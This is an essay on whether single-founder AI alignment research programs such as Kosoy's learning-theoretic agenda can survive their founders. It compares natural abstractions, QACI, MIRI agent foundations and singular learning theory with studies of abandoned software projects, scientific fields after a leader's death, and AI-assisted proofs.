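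AI systems have recently given a small team another way to get more done. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that they developed their paper on robust bandits over a few months, in many brainstorming sessions with OpenAI's models. They did most of the work of proving the hardness results and the first regret bound, which grows as *T*^(2/3). When they gave GPT-6 Astra their notes, it improved the bound to roughly √*T*, the best possible rate.

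The improvement needed a new idea. Instead of waiting for the end of a fixed block, the better algorithm checks after every round and ends the block as soon as the average outcome has strayed too far from what it expected. Apart from smaller factors, its regret is at most

λ + *T*/λ,

where λ sets the size of the penalty for unexpected outcomes. For a million rounds and λ = 1,000, each term is 1,000, compared with 10,000 in the first version.

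A mentor might have given this problem to a strong trainee. If AI can do such work regularly, a shortage of competent provers may stop being the bottleneck, which would weaken the argument for recruiting many contributors. One paper is little evidence of that, and the model started from months of human notes. Kosoy and Pathak had to choose the problem and guide the models through many drafts of the appendix proofs. More proofs would also give Kosoy more to check.

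## Other alignment programs that began with one person

Other programs that began with one person have had the same trouble finding collaborators, with very different results. Examples include John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, Tamsin Leake's QACI proposal, Scott Garrabrant's work at MIRI and Daniel Murfet's use of singular learning theory. By the autumn of 2026, Garrabrant and Murfet both worked at Resolution, a new organisation with a grant of up to $160 million. Natural abstractions was getting less attention than it once had, and it was unclear whether anyone still worked on QACI.

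### John Wentworth and natural abstractions

Wentworth hypothesizes that humans and AI systems will come to describe the world with roughly the same concepts, because only some summaries of the world are useful. Someone predicting whether a gas will burst its container, for example, needs to know the gas's pressure but not the path of every molecule. If the hypothesis is right, a capable AI should have concepts close to the human ideas of a tree or a person, and researchers could use those concepts to specify what the AI should protect. Wentworth presented the hypothesis in episode 15 of AXRP (2022) as part of a plan to understand agency in general, from bacteria looking for sugar to financial markets.

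His telephone theorem helps explain why so few details matter far away. Suppose people pass a description of a playing card along a chain. Everyone repeats the colour correctly, but one time in ten a person replaces the number with a random one. The chance that nobody has replaced the number is 12 per cent after 20 people and about half a per cent after 50, while the colour is always right. Roughly, the theorem shows that only the information each step preserves perfectly remains at the end of a very long chain.

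A newcomer needs probability, information theory and Pearl's causal diagrams, which is less than infra-Bayesianism requires. But some of Wentworth's proofs weren't rigorous enough for other people to rely on, and Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) made several of his results rigorous in *Natural Abstractions*. Lawrence Chan formally proved the telephone theorem. Leon Lang formally proved a theorem about when a short summary can replace a large amount of data, as the average and the spread can for a million normally distributed heights. Erik Jenner wrote most of the text and separated the program into its main claims. The three also criticised the program's progress, its relevance to alignment and Wentworth's methods. Like Matolcsi, they learned a theory well enough to doubt it, but their work also made the theory easier for others to check.

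Wentworth also recruited through MATS, where his workshops taught general research skills. One trainee wrote up the exercises day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* so that others could do them at home. The trainee called the program a very good experience but guessed that Wentworth emphasised some skills more than other alignment researchers would. *MATS Models*, a post about the roles a research team needs, recommends having somebody who can question a colleague about a vague intuition until it is clear enough to formalise, and who can then write the explanation for everyone else. This role, which Kosoy's stream did not have, is a direct attempt to make one person's ideas usable by others.

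Trainees could easily apply their general skills to other subjects. Interest in natural abstractions later fell, probably because Wentworth was writing less about the hypothesis, newer experimental topics had attracted many researchers, and he had stopped mentoring at MATS, so fewer beginners encountered his ideas. By 2025 he was developing the mathematics with a collaborator, David Lorell.

### Tamsin Leake and QACI

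Leake's proposal was partly a response to Kosoy. An early version of Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation would have used mathematics to identify the user and infer the user's utility function. Leake thought it was hard to predict whether the result would capture the part of a person's mind that we would want an AI to serve. In Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a person receives a question as a computer file, works on it for a period such as a day, and saves the answer as another file. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question.

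The AI has to work out this answer without anyone living through the day. An imagined person can also pass on unfinished work as the question for the next imagined day, so a problem that takes someone three years would need about 1,100 such days.

Leake still had to define the goal in mathematics. A complete description of the physical world would list particles or fields but would not label the ones that make up the question file. The definition therefore needs a rule for finding the file, and a badly chosen rule could "find" any file in a large enough cloud of gas. Orthogonal's reading guide, *the QACI alignment plan*, has a group of posts on this problem alone. In 2023 Leake and Julia Persson published a full formal version, *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, which they thought had most of the critical details.

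QACI covers only half of the plan. Orthogonal, the non-profit that Leake founded in Europe in 2023, also needed an AI that could take a formal goal and choose actions to pursue it, which nobody has built. Leake suggested that the AI might use infra-Bayesian physicalism to reason about the imagined questions, so a newcomer might have to learn the hardest part of the LTA as well as QACI.

At its launch, Orthogonal had several researchers who intended to work full-time, and it hoped to run a fellowship if it could raise enough money. One reader was sad that its research drew so few comments, and thought this was because people felt they had to respond to the technical content in a sophisticated way. Another donated $15,000 despite thinking the organisation had a pretty low chance of making a difference.

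Orthogonal had also decided to be careful about what it published, in case its work helped somebody build dangerous AI. It considered unlisted posts a reasonable default and discussed its research mainly on its own website and Discord server. This caution may be wise, but it makes strangers less likely to find a problem and solve it. In March 2026, Orthogonal's donation page still carried the launch text, in which Leake described researchers who intended to join.

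### Scott Garrabrant and agent foundations at MIRI

Garrabrant worked on how to reason about facts that are already settled but hard to work out. In 2016 he and four colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which a share in a true statement eventually pays $1. Suppose the market always charged 50 cents for a share in "this digit of π is 7", for digits too distant to compute. A trader could sell the shares, pay out about one time in ten, and make an average of 40 cents on each. Logical induction sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 estimator relies on a similar betting argument.

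His later theory of finite factored sets is about inferring what came first. Suppose someone has 100 pairs of readings from two switches, A and B, but no record of the times.

| | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 72 | 8 |
| A off | 2 | 18 |

The two switches match 90 per cent of the time whether A is on or off. But they match 97 per cent of the time when B is on and only 69 per cent when B is off. The position of A and whether the switches match therefore appear to be independent, and together they determine B. Unless the independence is a coincidence, A came before B, as it would if B were a copy of A with occasional errors. You can't work out which came first from a standard causal diagram that contains only A and B, because it doesn't include "matching" as a variable.

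Logical induction requires mathematical logic and computability theory, while the basics of finite factored sets need only elementary set theory and probability. *Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant wrote with Demski, explains the motivation for both.

MIRI employed Garrabrant, Demski and a few others as its Agent Foundations team, so a newcomer who was good enough could earn a salary doing this work. The team depended on the support of MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose enthusiasm for research had been falling for years. In December 2020, according to a later MIRI strategy update, Soares wrote that a separate research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI supported agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while it looked for more promising plans.

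MIRI (2024) announced in June that the team would leave at the end of the month. AI had advanced so quickly that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group that would raise its own restricted funds while MIRI handled administration, but it decided that parting ways made the most sense.

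One reader of MIRI's newsletter was surprised, because MIRI was campaigning to halt AI development and a pause is useful only if somebody uses the extra time. The reader also asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others would support themselves. In August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't found funding. The decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs had taken more. MIRI went on to expand its communications work and wanted to hire two to eight people for it ahead of 2026.

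The research team has since re-formed. In 2026, Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. They are working on what concepts are, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. Two of these subjects build on ideas that Eisenstat and Demski developed, so the team's research problems no longer come only from Garrabrant. Gillen was once a MATS trainee, as he recalls in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*.

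Gillen doesn't think MIRI was wrong about time. He expects this work, like most AI safety research, to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon, and he considers delaying it a higher priority. He still sees value in slowly adding to what people know about alignment.

### Daniel Murfet and singular learning theory

Murfet started from an existing theory and asked what it could contribute to alignment. Singular learning theory, founded by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, uses geometry to explain which solutions learning systems reach. It describes how a model's loss, a measure of its errors, changes with the model's parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter *w* and its loss is *w*². The loss stays below 0.0001 as long as *w* is within 0.01 of zero. If the loss is *w*⁴ instead, *w* can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, a range ten times as wide. Watanabe's learning coefficient,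 λ, is lower for the wider range (1/4 instead of 1/2), and a solution with a lower λ counts as simpler.

With *n* training examples, a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

*nL* + λ ln *n*,

where *L* is its average loss, leaving out smaller terms. Suppose a simple solution has *L* = 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complex one has *L* = 0.10 and λ = 15. After 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 179 and the complex one about 204, so the learner prefers the simple one. After 10,000, the scores are about 1,192 and 1,138, and the preference has reversed. The change comes at about 4,200 examples. Researchers hope that sudden changes of this kind will show when a neural network acquires a new ability or a dangerous tendency.

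A newcomer needs algebraic geometry to prove new theorems in this area, and it is at least as difficult as the mathematics behind infra-Bayesianism. Experiments are much easier to begin. A programmer can save a small network partway through training, add noise to its parameters, and measure how much its loss increases on average. Multiplying that increase by *n*/ln *n*, where *n* is the number of examples, gives an estimate of λ. For 10,000 examples and an average increase of 0.02, the estimate is about 22. Timaeus, an organisation set up to apply the theory to alignment, reported in its review of 2024 that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements even for large models.

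Timaeus also found in experiments that small language models learn in distinct stages, some of which aren't visible in the overall loss. Another experiment trained small transformers on varying numbers of versions of a simple prediction task. Transformers trained on only a few versions memorised them, while those trained on many learned a general method. With an intermediate number, they first learned the general method and then replaced it with memorised answers. Timaeus explained this as a competition between loss and complexity, as in the calculation above.

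In episode 31 of AXRP (2024), Murfet described how he came to this work. He was an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne who had become curious about deep learning. He opened Watanabe's book, thought its claim that geometry was useful for statistics couldn't be true, put it away and later returned to it. He wasn't yet working on alignment when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a mathematically trained alignment researcher, emailed to ask whether the theory was relevant to it. Murfet missed the first email, and when he did answer, he said it wasn't.

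He changed his mind for two reasons. He had long considered the control of intelligent machines a serious problem but not a pressing one, and Gietelink Oldenziel made him notice that he now also believed AI would work. He also found it harder to stay motivated by ordinary mathematics, which he saw as adding a brick to a wall that humanity was building together. If a machine could soon lay the same brick in seconds for a few cents, his time seemed better spent on other things. His former master's student Matthew Farrugia-Roberts had talked to him about alignment more than anyone else had.

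As a mathematician, Murfet had immediately understood some alignment work, including Kosoy's and Garrabrant's papers, but they seemed far from the learning theory he knew. He joined the field when he saw a use for that theory. Pathak's background in learning theory made a similar difference to the LTA. Both cases suggest that experienced mathematicians are easier to recruit to a program if they can use methods they already know.

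Timaeus started in October 2023 with a team of four. It credited Murfet with establishing the agenda, but its executive director was Jesse Hoogland, who had studied physics. Timaeus organised conferences, a retreat and a hackathon within a few months, published a list of project ideas, and hired research assistants. It named research training as a primary focus alongside research. By early 2025, its budget had grown from $145,000 to about $2.5 million a year, and its team from four people to eight. It later advertised starting salaries of $70,000 to $140,000 (Timaeus), which is within the range ALTER had offered for one mathematician in 2022, so higher pay doesn't explain why Timaeus grew and ALTER didn't.

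Some people outside Timaeus also work on the theory. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, employs Murfet's former master's student Liam Carroll to build safety tools using the theory, and Timaeus pays part of the cost. MATS lists Hoogland as the leader of several research projects, so trainees don't depend on Murfet for research problems.

In 2026, Murfet, Hoogland and other leaders of Timaeus joined researchers from AISI's alignment team to found Resolution, which aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and the need for computing power. The guaranteed part would pay for 540 years of one researcher's work at CORAL's cost of $200,000 a year, though Resolution will spend much of that money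 on computing.

### What went with a wider base

The table compares the four programs on features that might help them spread. The number of people who publish without the founder is a minimum and includes people who write explanations or criticism.

| | Natural abstractions | QACI | Agent foundations | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic literature | In neighbouring fields | Very little | In neighbouring fields | Decades of work on the theory itself |
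| Experiments within weeks | Possible, but rarely central | None | Few | Many |
| Paid team | None of any size | Planned, actual size unclear | Until June 2024, and again in 2026 | Since 2023 |
| Second person who sets problems | Possibly Lorell | None known | Demski, Eisenstat | Hoogland |
| People who publish without the founder | At least 3 | None known | At least 2 | At least 4, not counting statisticians |

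(Wentworth's three are Chan, Lang and Jenner. Murfet's four are Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, who explained a paper on measuring λ, and Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob, who wrote about a network that does modular addition.)

The program with the widest base has all four features, and QACI, which has the narrowest, has almost none. This suggests that the features help, but four cases are too few to establish it. The features also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. For example, a paid team can run experiments, and good experiments attract money for a bigger team. Singular learning theory also had the advantage of being about neural networks, which many researchers and funders already cared about.

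The academic literature clearly helped Murfet, who learned the theory from a book in Melbourne when most of its few experts were in Japan. When AXRP interviewed him, other mathematicians were still answering questions he couldn't. For example, Miki Aoyagi had proved that one of the smaller terms missing from the formula above rises and falls by larger and larger amounts as a certain kind of network gets deeper, and Murfet's friend Simon Pepin Lehalleur wanted to understand this geometrically. Neither needed Murfet to explain why the question was interesting. But the literature wasn't enough by itself. Watanabe's theory had existed for decades before anyone applied it to alignment, and that happened only after somebody wrote to Murfet.

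Experiments probably help newcomers most, because they let newcomers find their own mistakes without asking the program's founder. Timaeus tested its method for estimating λ on models where the exact answer was known, and a beginner can repeat such a test. In pure theory, a beginner can check a proof but has no comparable way to check a definition. This may also explain how the SPAR group's 14 trainees finished a working infra-Bayesian agent in a few months without Kosoy's help.

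Agent foundations is the best evidence for the value of a second person who can set problems. The team lost its salaries in 2024 but still came back with a research plan, which Gillen announced rather than Garrabrant. More than one person on the team had ideas worth funding. The team's history also shows the weakness of relying on a single sponsor for salaries, because MIRI stopped paying the team when two people there lost confidence in the work.

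The founders seem to have written little about why their mentoring succeeded or failed. In a 2023 announcement, Timaeus blamed the field's slow growth on a shortage of senior researchers and mentors, and planned to bring in established scientists through concrete projects. A researcher from the University of Melbourne, evidently Murfet, commented that he had plenty of experience supervising students, but that building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem". His supervising experience is a plausible reason for his success, since several of the people who spread his ideas were former students, and universities had been paying him to train such people for years.

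A wide base hasn't yet made any of these programs successful at alignment. A reader of the 2023 announcement asked whether the sudden changes the theory predicts really occur in full-sized networks, and was told that this was not yet established. Three years later, Resolution wrote that none of the existing non-profits working on alignment theory, which included Timaeus, had affected how companies train their most advanced systems.

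Resolution may also train fewer newcomers than Timaeus did. It acknowledges that researchers learn to choose good theorems and definitions through long experience and intensive mentoring, and that AI systems can't yet choose them as well as the best humans. But it doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and it admits that it may unintentionally reduce their opportunities by competing for the senior researchers who could have taught them. Gillen's team does plan to take interns and junior researchers, but only after it has hired more people with experience.

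## What happens when the central person stops

Kosoy still works on the LTA, so nobody knows how it would fare without her. In software and biomedical science, enough projects and fields have lost their central people for researchers to compile statistics on what happened next. In mathematics there are only individual cases, but they are more like the LTA.

### Software projects that lost their main developers

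Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They estimated each project's bus factor by identifying each file's main authors, then finding the smallest group who were main authors for at least half the files. In 57 per cent of projects, that group was one person.

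A developer counted as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. By this measure, 315 projects (16 per cent) had lost all their main developers at least once. Of these, 128 (41 per cent) recovered because someone new took on enough of the work to become a main developer. Usually only one person did so. This happened within a year in 64 per cent of the recoveries and took more than two years in only 12 per cent.

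The other 187 projects received a median of 126 more changes from minor contributors, but nobody took charge. A research program could also look active while nobody is leading it.

People who had already contributed rescued half of the recovered projects, and complete newcomers rescued most of the rest. Avelino and colleagues asked the new main developers why they had stepped in, and 33 replied. Seventeen had been using the software, while only five mentioned wanting to save the project. Twelve said that friendly and active owners or members had helped them. Five had struggled to get permission to change the main copy of the code, in some cases because the owners had disappeared.

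The 41 per cent is probably too optimistic for the LTA, which has hardly any users. A company that depends on a piece of software has a reason to fix it as soon as it breaks, but nobody's product depends on a regret bound. A new maintainer can also test a change by running the code, which isn't possible with a new definition. But several of the developers thought a project was safer with a company behind it, and a funder willing to pay Kosoy's successor might help in the same way.

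Having more contributors didn't protect the projects. Those that recovered had a median of 32 developers when they lost their main ones, compared with 47 for those that didn't. The projects that recovered were also younger, so the others may have been closer to finished and less interesting to take over.

Some central people come back. *Myth* (2024), a paper that disputes how serious the loss of core developers is, cites a study of 18 open-source projects in which every core developer took at least one break. Forty-five per cent of them stopped for a year or more, and developers who had abandoned a project had a 35 to 55 per cent chance of returning.

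### Scientific fields after a leader's death

Developers may leave because a project is already failing, so the harm their departure does is hard to measure. A sudden death is a better test. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still doing research. They compared these coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had not died. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

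Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost ideas they couldn't replace, because the output of people who worked on the same topics as the dead scientist fell furthest. If the coauthors' output had fallen because they lost useful contacts, the coauthors of scientists with good connections to funders should have suffered most, but they didn't.

These coauthors were established academics with their own research, and the average star had 47 of them, which may explain why the drop wasn't larger. Pathak had published on learning theory before he met Kosoy, so he could probably carry on much as they did, though perhaps on another subject. A trainee who relies on her for a problem to work on would lose far more, but the study doesn't cover trainees.

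Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) applied the same approach to whole fields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, some sudden and some expected. They sorted papers into small subfields by topic and compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not. They excluded the stars' own papers.

| Authors of the papers | Change in papers after the star's death |
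|---|---|
| People who had written with the star | −20.7% |
| People who had not | +8.6% |
| Everyone | +5.2%, with a wide margin of error |

The total did not fall, because the star's collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers. For every 100 papers in a subfield, the collaborators wrote about two fewer after the death, and everyone else wrote about eight more.

In the LTA, the proportions are reversed. If people who had worked with the central person wrote 90 of every 100 papers, the same percentages would mean about 19 fewer papers from them and one more from everyone else. The program would also lose the central person's own papers, and Kosoy is an author of eight of the LTA's ten main results. The behaviour that kept biomedical fields going would therefore leave a program like hers much smaller.

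The outsiders did not continue the star's work either. Most were new to the subfield, and the growth came mainly from papers that didn't build on the star's publications. These papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. If Kosoy stopped, other people might take up her questions with different tools, as Wyeth already does with reflective oracles. That could be good for alignment, but it would not continue the LTA.

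Outsiders also show little sign of waiting for Kosoy to leave. Azoulay and colleagues think the stars deterred rivals simply by being eminent, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on grant panels and three had edited journals. Kosoy has spent years inviting people in. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small.

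### How Thurston emptied one field and filled another

A leading researcher can also drive others out of a field while still working in it. William Thurston began his career studying foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (Thurston, 1994), he recalled that he soon proved several dramatic theorems, including one that settles which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were telling each other to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped choosing the subject, and he soon moved on too.

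Thurston thought good problems remained. He blamed his papers, which gave his conclusions but not the background he had used to reach them, and his cryptic remarks, which most readers couldn't understand. He had also assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for theorems, and he had left them too little chance to do either.

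By the time Thurston wrote the essay, he thought few people understood foliations as well as the experts once had, although his most important theorems had been in print all along. Mathematicians did later resume work on some of the problems. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) describes how G. Meigniez returned to Thurston's ideas and showed that a 1965 theorem about three-dimensional spaces has no counterpart in higher dimensions. Published proofs made it possible to restart the work decades later, but they had not kept people working on it in the meantime.

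Thurston later turned to three-manifolds, three-dimensional spaces that may curve and close up on themselves. He conjectured that they all have a certain geometric structure, and he proved it for a large class. This time he put most of his effort into teaching people how he thought. He sent notes from his graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers found the notes inspiring, but often told him that their seminar had needed three weeks to work out the details of one section.

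At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the topologists needed the hour. Some parts took everyone an hour because nobody else had the concepts yet.

Thurston was also slow to publish proofs he already had, which gave others the chance to find their own and get the credit. By 1994 many mathematicians had a working knowledge of the subject and were adding to it. He expected that the proof of the full conjecture would not simply extend his own, and Grigori Perelman's proof of 2002 and 2003 did use a different method.

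As a result of this approach, the papers with the main parts of Thurston's proof got almost no feedback, and he lost touch with the subject as it developed. He thought this was almost inevitable, because a mentor who really wants to hand over a line of research has to stop thinking hard about it.

Kosoy has followed part of this example by recording lectures and giving trainees problems she could have kept for herself. But she has not given anyone else control over the direction of any major part of the LTA. Thurston also had an advantage she lacks, because thousands of professional topologists and geometers already had a reason to care about three-dimensional spaces.

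### Mochizuki's disputed proof

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, posted a proof of the abc conjecture. It rests on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed alone over many years.

The conjecture is about sums *a* + *b* = *c* in which the numbers share no prime factor. It compares *c* with the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 4 + 11 = 15, those primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, and their product, 330, is much larger than 15. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are only 2 and 3, and their product, 6, is smaller than 9. According to the conjecture, *c* is rarely much larger than the product. More exactly, for any fixed power above 1, only finitely many sums have a *c* larger than the product raised to that power.

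Other mathematicians tried hard to understand the proof. *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published* (2020) describes workshops in Japan in 2015 and international ones in 2016, none of which led to a shared understanding. Mochizuki refused to attend them. *Streit unter Mathematikern*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum, describes his style as pages of cryptic definitions, then brief proofs that the result follows from them. There have also been surveys of the theory and large prizes connected with the conjecture.

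In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix travelled to Japan to discuss the proof with Mochizuki and concluded that it had a gap nobody could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had treated different objects as if they were the same. A journal where he was chief editor published the proof in 2021. Its editors said he had taken no part in the decision.

The dispute has continued into 2026. Joshi (2025) argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that Mochizuki's original theory can't produce the many distinct structures it needs, but that Joshi's own theory can, and that it contains IUT as a special case. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most experts still consider the abc conjecture open and IUT flawed. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto, is organising a year of international research in 2027 and 2028, partly so that people can work together on related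 ideas outside the disputed theory.

Mochizuki blames a vicious circle in which other mathematicians won't spend years on IUT unless they are confident it is correct, but, he believes, can't understand its logic without studying it in detail. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, hopes to escape this circle with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. His plan has five stages and starts with the step that has received the most public attention. In April 2026 he was early in the first stage, and the code was still too sparse to release. He expected his own research group would probably have to write the outline of the first two stages, so this attempt to let others check the theory without him still depends on people close to him.

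The LTA has no comparable dispute over its proofs, and referees have accepted several of its recent papers. But it has a similar circular problem, because a mathematician may have to study it for months to find out whether it is worth studying. Lean could help with doubts about a proof, but not with Matolcsi's doubt that the theory would matter for real AI.

### What the LTA would need to keep

A program that loses its central person needs more than its published theorems to continue. Thurston's foliation papers preserved his proofs, but few people learned the way of thinking behind them. Mochizuki is still there to explain his proofs and definitions, but most experts don't accept his judgement that the proof works.

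| What has to survive | Where the LTA has it | What would be missing without Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Refereed papers, Kosoy's thesis and forum posts | Very little |
| Definitions | The same texts, with Gelb's sequence for the basics | Somebody to settle which version to use |
| A list of problems | The 2023 status report, the topics for ALTER's prize and some project ideas from 2025 | Her current priorities |
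| Unwritten reasons | Partly in footnotes, comments and lectures, and otherwise in a few people's memories | Probably most of those for the newest work |
| Someone who can judge progress | Appel, for infra-Bayesianism | Anyone known to be able to judge the whole program |

The definitions are less secure than they look. A successor could translate the results that exist only in the obsolete notation, but would first have to know which later changes were improvements and which only made a particular proof easier.

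A list of problems also goes out of date. The status report is more than three years old, and someone working from it alone wouldn't know which problems Kosoy has since solved, changed or lost interest in. Newcomers can still find one of her questions on the Alignment Project's list, but the list doesn't show how that question fits with the rest.

Unwritten reasons would be the easiest thing to save. Kosoy might need only an afternoon to write out the obstacle that her thesis mentions but doesn't explain, and that might save a stranger months. Appel probably remembers the reasons behind much of infra-Bayesianism, but he has less of a public record in the newer work on efficient prediction, which seems to depend almost entirely on one person.

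Finding a judge is much harder. Appel has the strongest record, but nobody outside the group can tell whether he would want to lead the program or whether funders would support him. MIRI's former agent-foundations team recovered after losing its sponsor, partly because more than one member could set problems.

While she is still there, Kosoy could find out more about what would happen if she stopped. Avelino and colleagues suggest that developers who are thinking of leaving look for possible successors first. At the LTA, Appel or Pathak could choose the problems in one area for a year, while Kosoy answers questions but makes no decisions. Someone could write down any reason they had to ask her for. The SPAR project, which went ahead without her, was an accidental trial of this kind, and its team missed the program's newer work on regret.

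### AI systems as provers and tutors

AI systems have become very good at producing proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he obtained with Claude, the company's AI system. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante. A day later, the communities that develop Lean and its main library said they were fully confident that the proof was correct. But there was no version that a person could read, and experts couldn't explain how it worked.

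A proof in Lean is only as useful as the statement it proves. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists four things the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about any such proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. The right statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to identify because Lean's library already contained a one-line version that Alpöge hadn't written.

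Buzzard's question about the statement would be the hardest for the LTA, because nobody has a settled formal definition of an aligned AI. OpenAI had a similar problem in September, when it announced a solution to a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that the proof passed checks by programs that community members had built. Mathematicians were still arguing over whether the proof answered the original question.

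Thurston thought that theorems were wasted if nobody else learned them, because he saw human understanding as the real product of mathematics. The LTA is partly an exception, because an engineer could rely on a checked guarantee about an AI system without following its 17 million lines of proof. But somebody would still have to check the guarantee's assumptions, and that takes the kind of knowledge that could be lost if Kosoy stopped working on the LTA.

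Alignment theorists reported similar strengths and weaknesses in 2026. GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm for robust bandits, but Kosoy and Pathak had chosen the problem, and Resolution still rates the best humans above AI systems at choosing theorems and definitions. That may change soon. De Moura recalls that Buzzard had planned five years of work to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean and laughed in April when somebody asked whether AI would help, but months later AI did the work in 11 days.

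AI could probably help beginners sooner than it could replace Kosoy. If somebody translated Appel's exercises into Lean, a beginner could find the mistakes in a proof without waiting for anyone to check it. A chatbot could also explain the three-ball urn as many times as a student needed. Kosoy and Pathak's experience with AI is not much evidence that it would help beginners, because they were experts who could tell when a model was wrong.

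An AI tutor would also struggle with whatever Kosoy had never written down. The mathematician Terence Tao calls the knowledge that surrounds a proof, including which approaches failed and why, its "penumbra". A model trained on the LTA's papers might guess why an approach failed, but a newcomer would have trouble telling a good guess from a bad one. It would be more helpful to use a model now to interview Kosoy and Appel and draft notes from their answers, which they could correct.

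Translating the theory into Lean might bring out some of the same knowledge. Mochizuki's first code came from trying to explain IUT to mathematicians who knew Lean well but his theory only slightly. He was surprised that Lean's main library had no formal treatment of the axioms of set theory as an object of study. He took this as a sign that many mathematicians were unfamiliar with a way of thinking that IUT depends on. The LTA's founders may take similar things for granted.

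AI models that prove theorems quickly could also discourage people from entering the LTA, as Thurston's rapid progress did in foliations. Kosoy recruits people by offering problems that are ready to work on, and trainees use those problems to learn the subject and build a reputation. If a model can solve them in a week, a doctoral student has less reason to start. People could still work on making the proofs understandable. OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and within weeks the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page. Anyone who did that for the LTA would learn a good deal about it, but universities and funders would have to give them credit for the work.

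If Kosoy stopped tomorrow, AI systems could probably keep proving theorems from her published problems. Appel or somebody else would still have to decide which results mattered and what to ask next. A future model might make those decisions too, but people would then be trusting an AI system's judgement about how to make AI safe before they had the theory that was supposed to show whether they could trust it.
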